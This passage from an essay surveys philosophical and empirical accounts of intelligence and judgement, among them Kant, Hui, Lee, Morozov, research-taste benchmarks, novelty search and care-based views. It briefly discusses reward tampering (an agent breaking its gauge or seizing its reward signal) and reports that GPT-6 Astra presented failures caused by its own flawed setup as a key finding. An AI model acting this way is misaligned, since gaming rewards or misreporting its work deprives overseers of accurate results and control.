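Her point about separate systems holds for protein folding and face matching but is out of date for language models, since a single model can now translate, write programs and learn unfamiliar games. The parlour trick also explains only those successes that depend on a reader imagining an author. It does not explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean, a proof checker, verified every step.

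Bender's argument about what the word hides does not depend on how capable the machines are. She cites an estimate that work on data makes up about 80 per cent of the effort behind a machine-learning product, and notes that companies usually pay very little for it. The word can also hide who is responsible for a decision. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that choosing between bids almost certainly takes judgement, and that elected politicians shirk their duty if they leave it to a machine. Even if Diella is highly intelligent, it matters whom a losing bidder can hold to account.

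*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to AGI as a goal without arguing that it is impossible. One objection is that the term creates an illusion of agreement. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A researcher, an investor and a voter could all support "AGI" while wanting quite different things.

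Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accuse Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence of presuming that a measure can be neutral about values. Counting all goals and giving the simplest the most weight is a choice, even if it favours no particular goal, and a hospital would choose differently. The formula may be a good theoretical measure, but it cannot be used to decide which abilities are worth building.

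They propose that researchers pursue many specific goals instead, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, and admit that they cannot rule this out. But they argue that people want AGI largely because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term attracts hype however carefully someone defines it. However, general training has turned out to be a good way to produce many specific abilities. A team that wants a better translator or proof assistant may sensibly start with a general model, though it would then be using generality as a means to a specific goal.

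In *Language Machines* (2025), the literary scholar Leif Weatherby rejects the word "intelligence" for almost the opposite reason to Bender. She thinks language models lack meaning because they have only the form of language, whereas he thinks much of meaning lies in the form. He draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words. "Warm", for example, means what it does partly because English also has "hot" and "tepid". A language model learns a great many such relations, so in Weatherby's view it produces real language, and therefore culture, whether or not it thinks. He criticises what he calls "remainder humanism", which defines human beings by whatever machines cannot yet do and so has to change its definition each time the machines improve.

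If Weatherby is right, the success of language models is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is prediction and instrumental control. Generations of speakers have put jokes, arguments and methods of reasoning into language, and a system that predicts language well can draw on all of them. Some of the intelligence would then belong to the culture that produced the text. This accounts better for a model's sonnets than for how GPT-6 Astra learned games that came without instructions, since Astra had to discover for itself what its actions did. Weatherby could still point out that Astra made these discoveries by writing notes in a symbolic shorthand.

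## Is judgement different from prediction and control?

Bender objected to Albania's chatbot minister because choosing between bids takes judgement, and Weizenbaum made a similar argument about sentencing criminals. Judgement is the strongest candidate for a part of intelligence that the identity claim leaves out. But people use the word for at least three abilities, and the identity claim accounts for some of them better than others.

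### Knowing what outcomes are worth

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Even with a prediction, a decision still requires judgement, by which they mean working out what each possible outcome is worth.

A bank deciding whether to refuse a suspicious card payment needs to know both the probability of fraud and how much it would lose by refusing the payment and offending an honest customer.

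The bank can work out part of that figure by prediction, since it can forecast how many offended customers will leave. But forecasting can't settle whether the bank should also count a customer's embarrassment at the checkout, which may cost it nothing. A machine can learn to predict people's judgements from enough examples of their decisions, as Agrawal and his colleagues note, but someone still has to make the judgements it learns from.

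A defender of the identity claim can accept all of this, because instrumental control takes a goal as given and judgement in the economists' sense supplies the goal. The harder question is whether supplying it well takes intelligence. It seemed to when Ruth tried to work out what a good retirement would be.

### Answering to the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contrasts judgement with reckoning. Reckoning manipulates representations, such as numbers, words or maps, with no commitment to what they represent. Someone with judgement treats the world as the standard for those representations and cares whether they are right. For example, a navigator's chart and depth gauge may both indicate deep water while waves are breaking ahead. A navigator with judgement distrusts both because she cares whether there are rocks there.

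If an engineer added a camera, the ship's computer would also lower its estimate of the depth. Smith could answer that the camera only adds another representation. But the navigator also knows about the rocks only through her senses, so this answer alone does not distinguish her from the computer.

A better way to separate them is to ask what each would do if it could tamper with the gauge. A system whose only goal is a gauge reading of "deep" could succeed by breaking the gauge, much as Legg and Hutter's agent would give itself the maximum reward for ever if it controlled the signal. The navigator would gain nothing by breaking the gauge, because she wants to miss the rocks. Defenders of the identity claim can say that the tampering system is bad at instrumental control because it fails to bring about the outcome that matters. That is a good reply, but it requires them to define goals by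 what happens in the world, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the reward signal.

Smith thinks present AI can only reckon. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, doubts that the distinction between reckoning and judgement can hold much longer.

### Finding a rule for the case

Immanuel Kant distinguished two uses of judgement in his *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790). Determinative judgement applies a rule that someone already has, as when a doctor recognises measles from a rash. Reflective judgement starts from a particular case and looks for a concept or rule that fits it. In 1981 doctors in Los Angeles reported five previously healthy young men with a rare pneumonia that usually affects people with weak immune systems. No known disease explained the cases, so the doctors and their colleagues had to find a new concept, which became AIDS.

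A predictor may be able to find an unknown rule. Solomonoff's ideal predictor bases its predictions on every program that fits the data, and ARC's puzzles require the player to find a rule from a few examples. But ARC's designers chose an answer for each puzzle, whereas the doctors had no guarantee that a single disease caused all five cases.

Kant thought that such a search needs the guiding assumption that nature is orderly enough for people to understand, and that judgement gives itself this assumption. Solomonoff's preference for short programs plays a similar role, but a mathematician chose it. If reflective judgement differs from machine learning, the difference may lie less in the search than in where its standards come from.

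### Hui on recursive machines

In *Kant Machine* (2026), Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology at Erasmus University Rotterdam, uses Kant to ask whether machines can be intelligent and whether they can be moral. His account of modern machines is based on recursion, in which a process takes its own earlier results as input. In an earlier e-flux interview, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he compares recursion to a spiral because each loop differs from the last.

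*Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (Erasmus University Rotterdam, 2026) describes Hui's contrast between a clock and an organism. A clock stops if it loses one gear, but a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and keeps walking. Hui thinks that Wiener's feedback machines blurred this contrast, because they too can correct themselves. A language model is recursive because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and because each error during training changes the model that makes the next prediction.

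Recursion lets machines treat noise and failure as information and improve their decisions, so Hui rejects the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room as a description of today's AI. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. Hui thinks this describes an eighteenth-century automaton, which runs through fixed steps, better than it describes a machine that learns.

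Hui calls feedback a basic form of reflection, though a "purely formal" one. A learning machine still needs people to distinguish right decisions from wrong ones, and companies often hire cheap labour in developing countries to do it. He also doesn't think more data will be enough, and cites Jorge Luis Borges's story of Funes, a man who forgets nothing and therefore cannot generalise. People who identify intelligence with prediction can agree with him about Funes, since a predictor that memorises its data has not found a short rule behind them.

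Hui distinguishes machines from beings with moral autonomy, which for Kant means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason. In Hui's view, a machine always follows rules that someone else imposed. Roome's *Book Review* (2026) quotes Hui's proposal for a "Kant test" to succeed the Turing test. A chatbot could pass a moral Turing test by talking about promises as a decent person would, but to pass the Kant test it would have to hold itself to a law that it had given itself.

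Nobody could run this test by watching behaviour. Kant held that experience can never establish with certainty that a person acted purely from duty, so no human could prove that they had passed either. If a machine is by definition something that follows imposed rules, as Hui holds according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary, then no discovery about AI could count for or against the claim. The meaning of "imposed" is also unclear, because developers choose a network's data and training objective but do not write most of the rules it ends up following.

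### Is alignment the wrong question?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend or follow norms that people accept. Hui thinks this starts from the wrong question, partly because norms differ between cultures and even within one country. A developer who aligns a model with "human values" has to choose whose values to use. He also thinks a machine that obeys the right norms still lacks moral autonomy, so its users cannot hand their judgement over to it. His examples are weapons that select targets and chatbots that tell people what they want to hear.

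The question of whose norms an AI should follow is a serious one, though people with very different values may still agree that an AI should not help someone make a bioweapon. The point about autonomy is a weaker objection to alignment. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would be dangerous because of what it does, and a safer machine need not be a moral agent. A surgeon's assistant that reliably stops when told to is useful even if it doesn't understand why stopping matters.

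Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, agrees that alignment cannot be a neutral encoding of shared values, but he treats it as a more political problem. It concerns the procedures people use to negotiate norms, and who can hold the responsible institutions to account. He criticises Hui's comparison of machines with slaves for crediting AI with too much autonomy, when people and companies hold the real power to set its objectives.

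### Lee's reply: a repeated test gains no authority

Lee mainly objects that Hui joins several different operations into one history, in which mechanical steps become feedback, feedback becomes learning and learning becomes reflection. Each operation involves some return to an earlier state, but the return serves a different purpose in each.

Suppose an exam board trains a program to mark essays as its examiners do. Feedback is the difference between the program's mark and an examiner's. Learning is the resulting change in the program, which might give more weight to length if the examiners reward longer essays. Reflection would mean asking whether length is a good reason to give an essay a higher mark. Training on another million essays would help the program apply the board's standard more accurately without improving the standard itself.

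Training also moves a program toward whatever target it is given. Suppose a program adjusts a number w to make (w − 3)² as small as possible, and each step moves w halfway to the best value. Starting from 0, w goes to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. If someone changed the 3 to 30, w would approach 30 in the same way. Lee argues more generally, in Kant's terms, that endless recursion cannot turn a standard from outside into a law that the system gives itself.

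Engineers could add a second loop that evaluates the marking scheme, perhaps by how well its marks predict students' later success. But then nothing in the system tests whether later success is the right standard. A third loop could test that, but only against another standard. Lee is right that adding loops does not by itself end this regress.

Lee finds support in a founding paper of neural networks, published in 1943 by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They modelled a neuron as a device that either fires or does not, and showed that networks of such devices can carry out logical operations. In a network with circular connections, an event can affect activity long afterwards, so the network behaves as if it remembers. Lee stresses that this represents memory formally but does not explain how remembering arises in a living brain, and that the network does not represent the past as past.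 He argues that a machine can similarly simulate reflection without adopting the principles by which it reflects.

Lee also separates training from use. A deployed model typically answers without changing its parameters, and if users' complaints later affect its training, that is because a company decided they should. Calling the whole process the machine's "self-correction" leaves out the people who run it.

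Lee and Hui reach the same conclusion about moral autonomy. Their disagreement matters because if feedback is already a simple form of reflection, it is natural to expect that more feedback will eventually lead to autonomy. Lee's distinctions block that expectation by requiring reflection to include authority over one's own standards, which is a demanding condition for anyone to meet.

### Do human standards pass the same test?

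A human examiner also got her standards from outside, from her own teachers, the exam board and a culture that values clear writing, and evolution shaped the preferences that made her willing to learn. If a standard from outside can never become one's own, she has no more judgement than the marking program.

Kant saw this problem. As Lee recounts, he compared a being whose inner states follow necessarily from earlier ones to a turnspit, a wind-up device that turns roasting meat. Having thoughts does not make such a being free if something earlier determined them all. Kant answered that people are also free in a way that lies outside the order of events in time. Someone who accepts this can say that humans pass the test and machines fail it, but must also explain why a machine could not be free in the same hidden way. Without such freedom humans fail too, so anyone who rejects Kant's answer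 needs a different test.

A more modest test is whether someone can question a standard and change it for good reasons, wherever it came from. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people improving their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank but only while standing on others. The examiner may read a brilliant short essay that scores poorly under the scheme and conclude that the scheme is wrong, based on her beliefs about the purpose of writing. She learned those beliefs from others too, but she can question each in turn.

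By this test, judgement is a matter of degree, and a machine might have some. A language model can already criticise a marking scheme when asked. It would be more impressive if it noticed a flaw in the scheme unasked, marked differently where it had the authority to, and dropped its criticism when an examiner answered it well. A defender of the identity claim could describe all this as predicting which scheme best serves a broader goal. That description fits when the goal is clear, but less well when the examiner is still working out what good writing is.

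A different objection, from Roome, is that Hui's moral reasoner thinks almost entirely alone. In life, people develop judgement slowly with others, through shared practices and real situations. For example, an examiner's colleagues challenge her marks, and a student can appeal. On this view, which is close to Habermas's, a standard gains authority by surviving other people's objections. Roome fears that overworked people who leave hard moral decisions to a fluent system will never develop judgement of their own.

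This account explains why nobody treats a marking program as answerable for its marks. But being answerable is partly a status that other people give someone, like being a judge or a guardian. If machines lack only that status, this doesn't count against identifying intelligence with prediction and control, because that claim is about abilities.

### Testing AI on research judgement

Researchers need judgement, which they often call "taste", to decide which problems deserve their time and which results matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the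 models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the previous round, in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its arithmetic may have been correct, but a good researcher would have suspected the setup first. The best models scored 65 per cent in that round, so the leading score rose by 17 points within a month.

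*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly, by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experts had preferred. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Fable 5 matched the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent on 92 pairs, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and the other models did no better than chance.

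The human figure depends on which judgements are counted. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53 per cent of the time. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement across all judgements afterwards was 49 per cent. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and the remaining filters raised it further. The models had no partner to talk to. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

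Some of the models' mistakes came from judging proposals as means to a stated end, much as critics of instrumental reason would expect. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well it did so. The models focused on this anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, and removing the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. But the bias is hardly a permanent limit, since removing the question was enough to eliminate it. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

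### Better at designing than at choosing

Models do much better once someone has defined the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured taste by how much computation a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who needs half as much as an expert has twice the expert's taste. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

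Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found a similar advantage for AI researchers on ten faults such as deception and sycophancy. The AIs' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas did not improve the AIs' results. Public benchmarks defined success in advance, so nobody had to judge which faults were worth fixing.

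In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This pattern fits the distinction between judging means and judging ends more closely than the overall scores do.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. But a scientist with an excellent idea that nobody else pursued would also score badly, so the measure partly tests conformity.

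### Why a gap would not show a difference in kind

A ten-year-old usually plays chess worse than an adult because the child has had less practice, not because the adult has a separate faculty. Models may likewise choose research questions badly because they have had little training in it. Developers mostly train them by rewarding answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether a question was worth asking. If experts' choices became a large part of that training, models might learn to choose as well as experts do.

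A lasting gap would be better evidence. If models kept improving at everything else for years but still chose problems poorly, despite serious attempts to train them to choose well, the simplest explanation might be that choosing well requires something beyond prediction and control. The results so far cover too short a time to show such a gap. The models that Baig and colleagues tested all came out within about a year, and Epoch's leading scores rose between October and November.

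A perfect score on TASTE would not show that a model has judgement in Smith's or Kant's sense. The test rewards a model for predicting what experts prefer, and a model could learn to do that from the experts' habits without assessing any proposals. A researcher with better judgement than the experts would lose marks where they disagreed. To test judgement, someone would have to let models and people choose different problems, wait for the results, and then decide which were worth having.

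## What other conceptions of intelligence are there, and what technology would they call for?

In the tests of taste, the researchers and models were already looking for a good problem. Some accounts of intelligence start earlier, with people who are not yet looking for anything. Others start with care, relationships or differences between cultures. Each account would lead engineers to build different things, just as a company that thinks of intelligence as prediction and control will mostly try to build better predictors and controllers.

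### The man in the stonefield

*Eolithism and Design*, a posthumously published essay by the American radio engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm (died 1941), contrasts two ways of making things. A designer knows roughly what he wants, chooses uniform materials with known properties, and works out the whole structure in his head before building it. Storm calls the other way eolithic, after eoliths, stones that archaeologists once thought early humans had picked up and slightly reshaped.

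He imagines a well-fed man strolling through a field of stones, thinking about nothing in particular. The man notices a stone that might do for a spearhead, and only then decides to make a spear. If the stone breaks badly while he shapes it, he can use it for something else. Children play in the same way. A pointed board gives a child the idea of a boat, and if it starts to look less like a boat, the child turns it into an aeroplane. Storm observed that if someone gives an ingenious child good tools, new timber and a plan to follow to the end, the child's ingenuity usually disappears.

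Evgeny Morozov builds on this essay in the Boston Review. He uses "ecological reason" for the kind of intelligence by which someone discovers goals while dealing with their surroundings, and he thinks it includes imagination, curiosity and originality. On this view, prediction and control leave out noticing that something could be worth doing. The General Problem Solver could not start until a person had described the goal, whereas the man in the stonefield finds the goal and the means together. His case also differs from Dewey's inquiry into ends, which begins when something is wrong, because Storm's man lacks nothing.

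Morozov doubts that a machine could exercise ecological reason, and compares this to asking one to take a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. A model trained on people's answers could produce plausible ones, but Morozov thinks they would be hollow because the model has no life of its own to shape what it sees. This is a good reason not to use the answers to learn about the model's hopes and fears, but a weaker reason to think that a model can't find new uses for things. A model that looked through a scrapyard and proposed useful objects nobody had thought of would be doing part of what the man in the stonefield does.

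Storm himself admits that where both the eolithic method and design are available, the designed article is "not only better adapted to the need but much more elegant". Nobody would want to fly in an airliner built the eolithic way. The eolithic method works best with irregular materials, as when a sawyer decides how to cut each log just before the saw's next pass. But Storm adds that mass production brings the method back. A man who needs a 20-gallon tank may find only 10-gallon tanks for petrol and 30-gallon tanks for baths, so he has to adapt one made for another use.

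Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, object that nothing in Morozov's argument requires people to reject instrumental reason. They point to his own example, an app he built explicitly to learn languages. Morozov had noticed a feature in one AI service and wondered if he could link it to two others. ChatGPT wrote the code in an afternoon, and the app made sixty stories with audio in fifteen minutes. Morozov compares ChatGPT to a workshop where the man can test what his stone is good for.

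Morozov answers that the man in the stonefield does have long-term projects, which he gets from his culture and keeps reinterpreting (Boston Review forum on Morozov's essay, as copied on the fan site More Dark Than Shark). This answer makes ecological reason more plausible but less radical, since the man may see a spearhead in the stone only because his people already hunt.

### Tools for deciding what to want

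Morozov thinks machines can't exercise ecological reason, so he asks what technology would help people exercise it. Terry Winograd, who compared AI with bureaucracy, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, asked a similar question in the 1980s. According to the Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), they used the term "ontological design" for the way inventions change the people who invent them.

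Their program, the Coordinator, had office workers label their messages as requests, promises and so on. If Anna asks Ben for a sales report by Friday, she labels her message a request, he labels his answer a promise, and both can then keep track of the promise until he delivers the report. Morozov objects that the program still helps people reach goals they already have, and he reports that critics complained it strengthened managers' control. Winograd replies in the forum that the program's underlying purpose was to make people explicit about their commitments to one another, although the marketing promised efficiency. Both can be right, because a record of promises helps colleagues rely on each other and also lets a manager see who is late.

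Before he worked with Winograd, Flores commissioned a much larger system called Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. In the early 1970s the government wanted workers to manage key industries as well as own them. Managers in an Operations Room would use statistics and charts from the factories to make decisions. During a strike by truck owners in 1972, the government used the project's telex network to keep supplies moving. A military coup ended the project in 1973. Cybersyn is a mixed example of ecological reason because, as Morozov acknowledges, it was meant to promote instrumental reason, though alongside debate about what the country's industries should do.

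The Argentinian scientist Oscar Varsavsky came closer with a method he called numerical experimentation. He wanted to use computer models to calculate what several styles of society would require, including "hippie", "authoritarian", "company-centric", "creative" and "people-centric" ones, so that citizens could choose between them. Planners often use such models to forecast a single future. Suppose a town has 100,000 hours of labour available each week, and a style with many private cars needs 110,000 hours while one with good buses needs 90,000. The townspeople learn that the first would require them to work longer and the second would leave 10,000 hours for something else.

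Numerical experimentation relies on prediction but leaves the choice of ends to people. Its weakness is that whoever builds the model decides which styles to include and which costs to count. If nobody has modelled a town that is quiet at night, citizens will not find it among the options. Morozov sees the same approach in participatory budgeting, where software shows residents the consequences of different ways to spend public money. He values it partly because residents can also dispute what the problem is.

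He warns that without a political movement, such projects turn into gadgets for solving problems. Nicholas Negroponte cited Storm's essay in a 1970 book and later founded the MIT Media Lab, which took money from companies and the Pentagon. In Morozov's account, the lab's playfulness became a selling point for consumer electronics. The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* also puts control first, and proposes letting citizens take part in investment decisions now made by venture capitalists, executives and state officials.

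Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, replies in the forum that the personal computer and the internet also came from the cybernetic tradition and were created by people who worked comfortably with governments and companies. These are strong counterexamples to the idea that only a radical political project can produce technology for open-ended use. Morozov can answer that large companies later took over much of the internet, which Tang accepts.

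### Searching without a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a version of the idea that people do better without a fixed goal. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many slightly different controllers for a robot, keeps those with the best scores, varies them and repeats the process. The obvious way to score a robot in a maze is by how close to the exit it finishes. In some mazes this score is misleading, because a robot that stops in a dead end beside the exit scores higher than one that gets only partway along the correct route, which first leads away from the exit.

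Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest finishing points.

Here x is the point where the robot finishes, and the μᵢ are the nearest points where other robots have finished, including some from earlier generations. If k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 metres from those points scores 2, and one that finishes 8, 10 and 12 metres away scores 10.

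In a highly deceptive maze, the search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, no better than choosing robots at random. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for being different, succeeded in 39. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search found the exit in only 5 of 100 runs and the other search in 2. Novelty search did worse than before because robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze. Rewarding difference therefore works when the surroundings limit the number of ways to be different.

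Lehman and Stanley give a general reason for the first result in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of progress towards it can guide the search. One of their cases is a picture of a skull that people bred on a computer by repeatedly choosing images they liked. When an algorithm tried to evolve the same picture by rewarding similarity to it, the results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. Stanley explains in his slides that the images leading to the skull did not look like one, and that people had chosen them because they were interesting for other reasons.

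Prediction can also help robots find a maze's exit when the search doesn't reward them for getting closer to it. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tests a search that rewards robots for behaving differently from what a predictor expects based on earlier robots. In one hard maze, surprise search found the exit in 99 of 100 runs and novelty search in 85. In the hardest maze, surprise search succeeded 67 times and novelty search 48 times, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit never succeeded.

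Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses some of the same ideas. A language model proposes changes to computer programs, and the system keeps a varied collection of programs as well as the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. But the user must supply a way to score each program, so the variety serves a goal that someone has already chosen.

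Novelty search has a goal too. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes it as a standard evolutionary algorithm with a measure of novelty in place of the usual score. Lehman and Stanley chose that measure, based it only on where each robot finished, and checked whether any robot had reached the exit. SAFE goes further by letting the scoring rules evolve along with the solutions, though its designers still had to decide how to select those rules. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), new behaviour is a by-product of the environment and an ordinary objective. These experiments are good evidence that aiming directly at a goal can be a bad way to reach it, but much weaker evidence that intelligence can do without goals.

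### Intelligence as care

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes that care drives intelligence. It defines stress as the gap between a being's present state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. For example, a robot in a nursing home might rate its low battery as a stress of 3 and a patient's pain as a 5. It would go to recharge if it cared only about itself, but would help the patient first if it cared about both.

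Doctor and colleagues compare beings by the largest goals each can work towards, measured in space and time. They call this range a cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. A bacterium can manage the sugar around it for the next few moments. A dog cares about more, but probably not about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after their deaths. A being's cognitive light cone differs from the range of what it can affect, since a person may care about a distant war but be unable to do anything about it.

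The range can also grow. Tiny channels join many of the body's cells and let chemical signals pass directly between them. When one cell is damaged, calcium can spread to its neighbours with nothing to mark which cell it came from. The cells therefore respond to the damage as if it were their own, which lets them cooperate on tasks such as building an organ. If the channels close, cells may go back to dividing for themselves, as in cancer. Doctor and colleagues find a parallel in the Buddhist ideal of the bodhisattva, who sees that there is no permanent self to protect and vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings.

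An engineer who followed this account would build systems that can recognise other beings' distress and treat it as a reason to act. The account also explains why a chess program seems less intelligent than its play suggests, because nothing outside the game matters to it.

However, an agent can have a wide range of concern without being kind. Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser would have an enormous light cone, because any matter in the galaxy that was not yet paperclips would cause it stress. Doctor and colleagues could answer that it ignores the stress of others, but that objection concerns what the machine cares about, not how far its concern reaches. Range also differs from skill, since someone may worry about the whole planet but be unable to solve much smaller problems. Doctor and colleagues describe intelligence in terms of both range and skill in navigating problems, but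 give no rule for combining them.

Winograd rejects the idea that care is a kind of intelligence. In the forum at More Dark Than Shark, he calls it a foundation of human meaning and quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". In slides from the Topos Institute (2025), he lists ten possible differences between people and computers, among them consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and then adds "Care". He wants technology that helps people look after one another, and warns against systems that work like an official who says he understands your concern but has to follow the rules. If Winograd is right that care is not intelligence, a machine's lack of care does not count against the identity claim, which is only about intelligence. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, by contrast, argues that what people care about grounds their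 intelligence and gives it direction.

The mathematician David Spivak gives a more precise account of caring. If we care about something, its condition can draw our attention back and change what we are doing. A father who hears his baby choke drops the phone without weighing the call against the baby. Spivak grants that computers can pursue the goals people give them, form subgoals and check their results against measurements. But he compares them to a wire that carries current from a battery elsewhere.

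### Kinship and culture

The accounts so far locate intelligence in a single being or population. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought and start with relationships instead. They ask how AI might join the circle of relationships that people have with one another, with animals and with the land, and they reject both treating machines as slaves and fearing them as masters. On this view, intelligence includes knowing what one owes to others and keeping those relationships in good order. A system that predicted a river's fish stocks perfectly could still lack this part of intelligence.

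In the Lakota thought that Kite describes, stones and metals can be beings in their own right. People who build a computer therefore have obligations to its materials and the places they came from, as well as to its users. An engineer's design would have to account for where the metal was mined and what will happen to the machine when it stops working.

The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media offers an example of technology based on relationships. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It used them to build speech recognition for Māori, under a licence that treats the organisation as the guardian of the recordings and not their owner. People contributed because they trusted the broadcaster to use their voices for the community.

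Te Hiku's software uses ordinary machine learning, so the project is a clearer example of a different way to govern data than of a different kind of intelligence. There are also two objections to the idea of kinship with machines. A machine may have no interests to respect, and talk of obligations to it could distract from the companies that control it. The reply is that people who think about relationships will look at those companies sooner, because they ask who made the machine, from what and for whom.

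Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also shift attention away from the single agent. They argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies. Like writing, markets and bureaucracies, these models let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, summarises information about harvests, weather and demand that no trader has in full, and a language model similarly summarises an enormous amount of writing. On this view, a model is more like a library than an intelligent agent.

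The literary scholar Ted Underwood gives a historical reason to take this view seriously. AI advanced over the last decade because models learned to imitate a vast and varied collection of texts and images, not because researchers discovered a general core of intelligence and then derived particular skills from it. If models are cultural technologies, developers should put more effort into showing users where information comes from and where sources disagree, much as societies with printing presses came to rely on editors and librarians.

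The comparison with a library was stronger when models mainly answered questions. Like Weatherby's account of language models, it fits GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games less well. Learning from culture doesn't show that models aren't agents, since people also learn most of what they know from others. Large models may be both cultural technologies and agents. If so, Farrell and his colleagues have described an important part of what the models do and given a good reason to study their effects on societies as well as their scores.

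### Different technologies for different worlds

Yuk Hui, who wrote *Kant Machine*, disputes the assumption that all societies are moving along one line of technical progress, some ahead of others. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that technical activities join a society's picture of the cosmos to its moral order, and he calls this union cosmotechnics. There can be several kinds of cosmotechnics, so he hopes for technodiversity, a variety of technologies that grow out of different ways of thinking.

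One of his examples is the butcher Pao Ding, from the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. Ordinary cooks need a new knife every month because they hack at bones. Pao Ding's knife is still sharp after nineteen years because he guides it through the natural gaps in the ox. He says he cares about the Dao, the way of things, which goes beyond skill. The lord watching him says he has learned from Pao Ding how to live. In this story, technical skill and an understanding of how to live belong together, while the definition of intelligence as prediction and control separates them.

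Hui has also described a modern alternative. In 2013 he and the computer scientist Harry Halpin argued that Facebook represents society as individuals with links between them. This determines what people can do on the site, since each user starts with a personal profile and then collects connections. Hui and Halpin proposed a network that people join through groups with shared projects. Engineers could build both networks with similar code, but the two designs reflect different beliefs about what a person is. Winograd, drawing on the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, similarly argues that conventional design tends to favour one global view of the world, which puts efficiency and growth ahead of cultural diversity.

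The best objection to Hui is that much of technology seems to work the same way whatever its makers believe. Chinese and American companies train language models by very similar methods, and a bridge has to carry its load in either country. In the early 1970s, the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou and her team isolated the malaria drug artemisinin after she found a hint in a fourth-century medical text. A different tradition supplied the idea, but doctors anywhere can run the same trials to find out if the drug works. Hui can still claim that varied traditions lead to discoveries that a single one would miss, but the case doesn't support a separate standard of success for each tradition.

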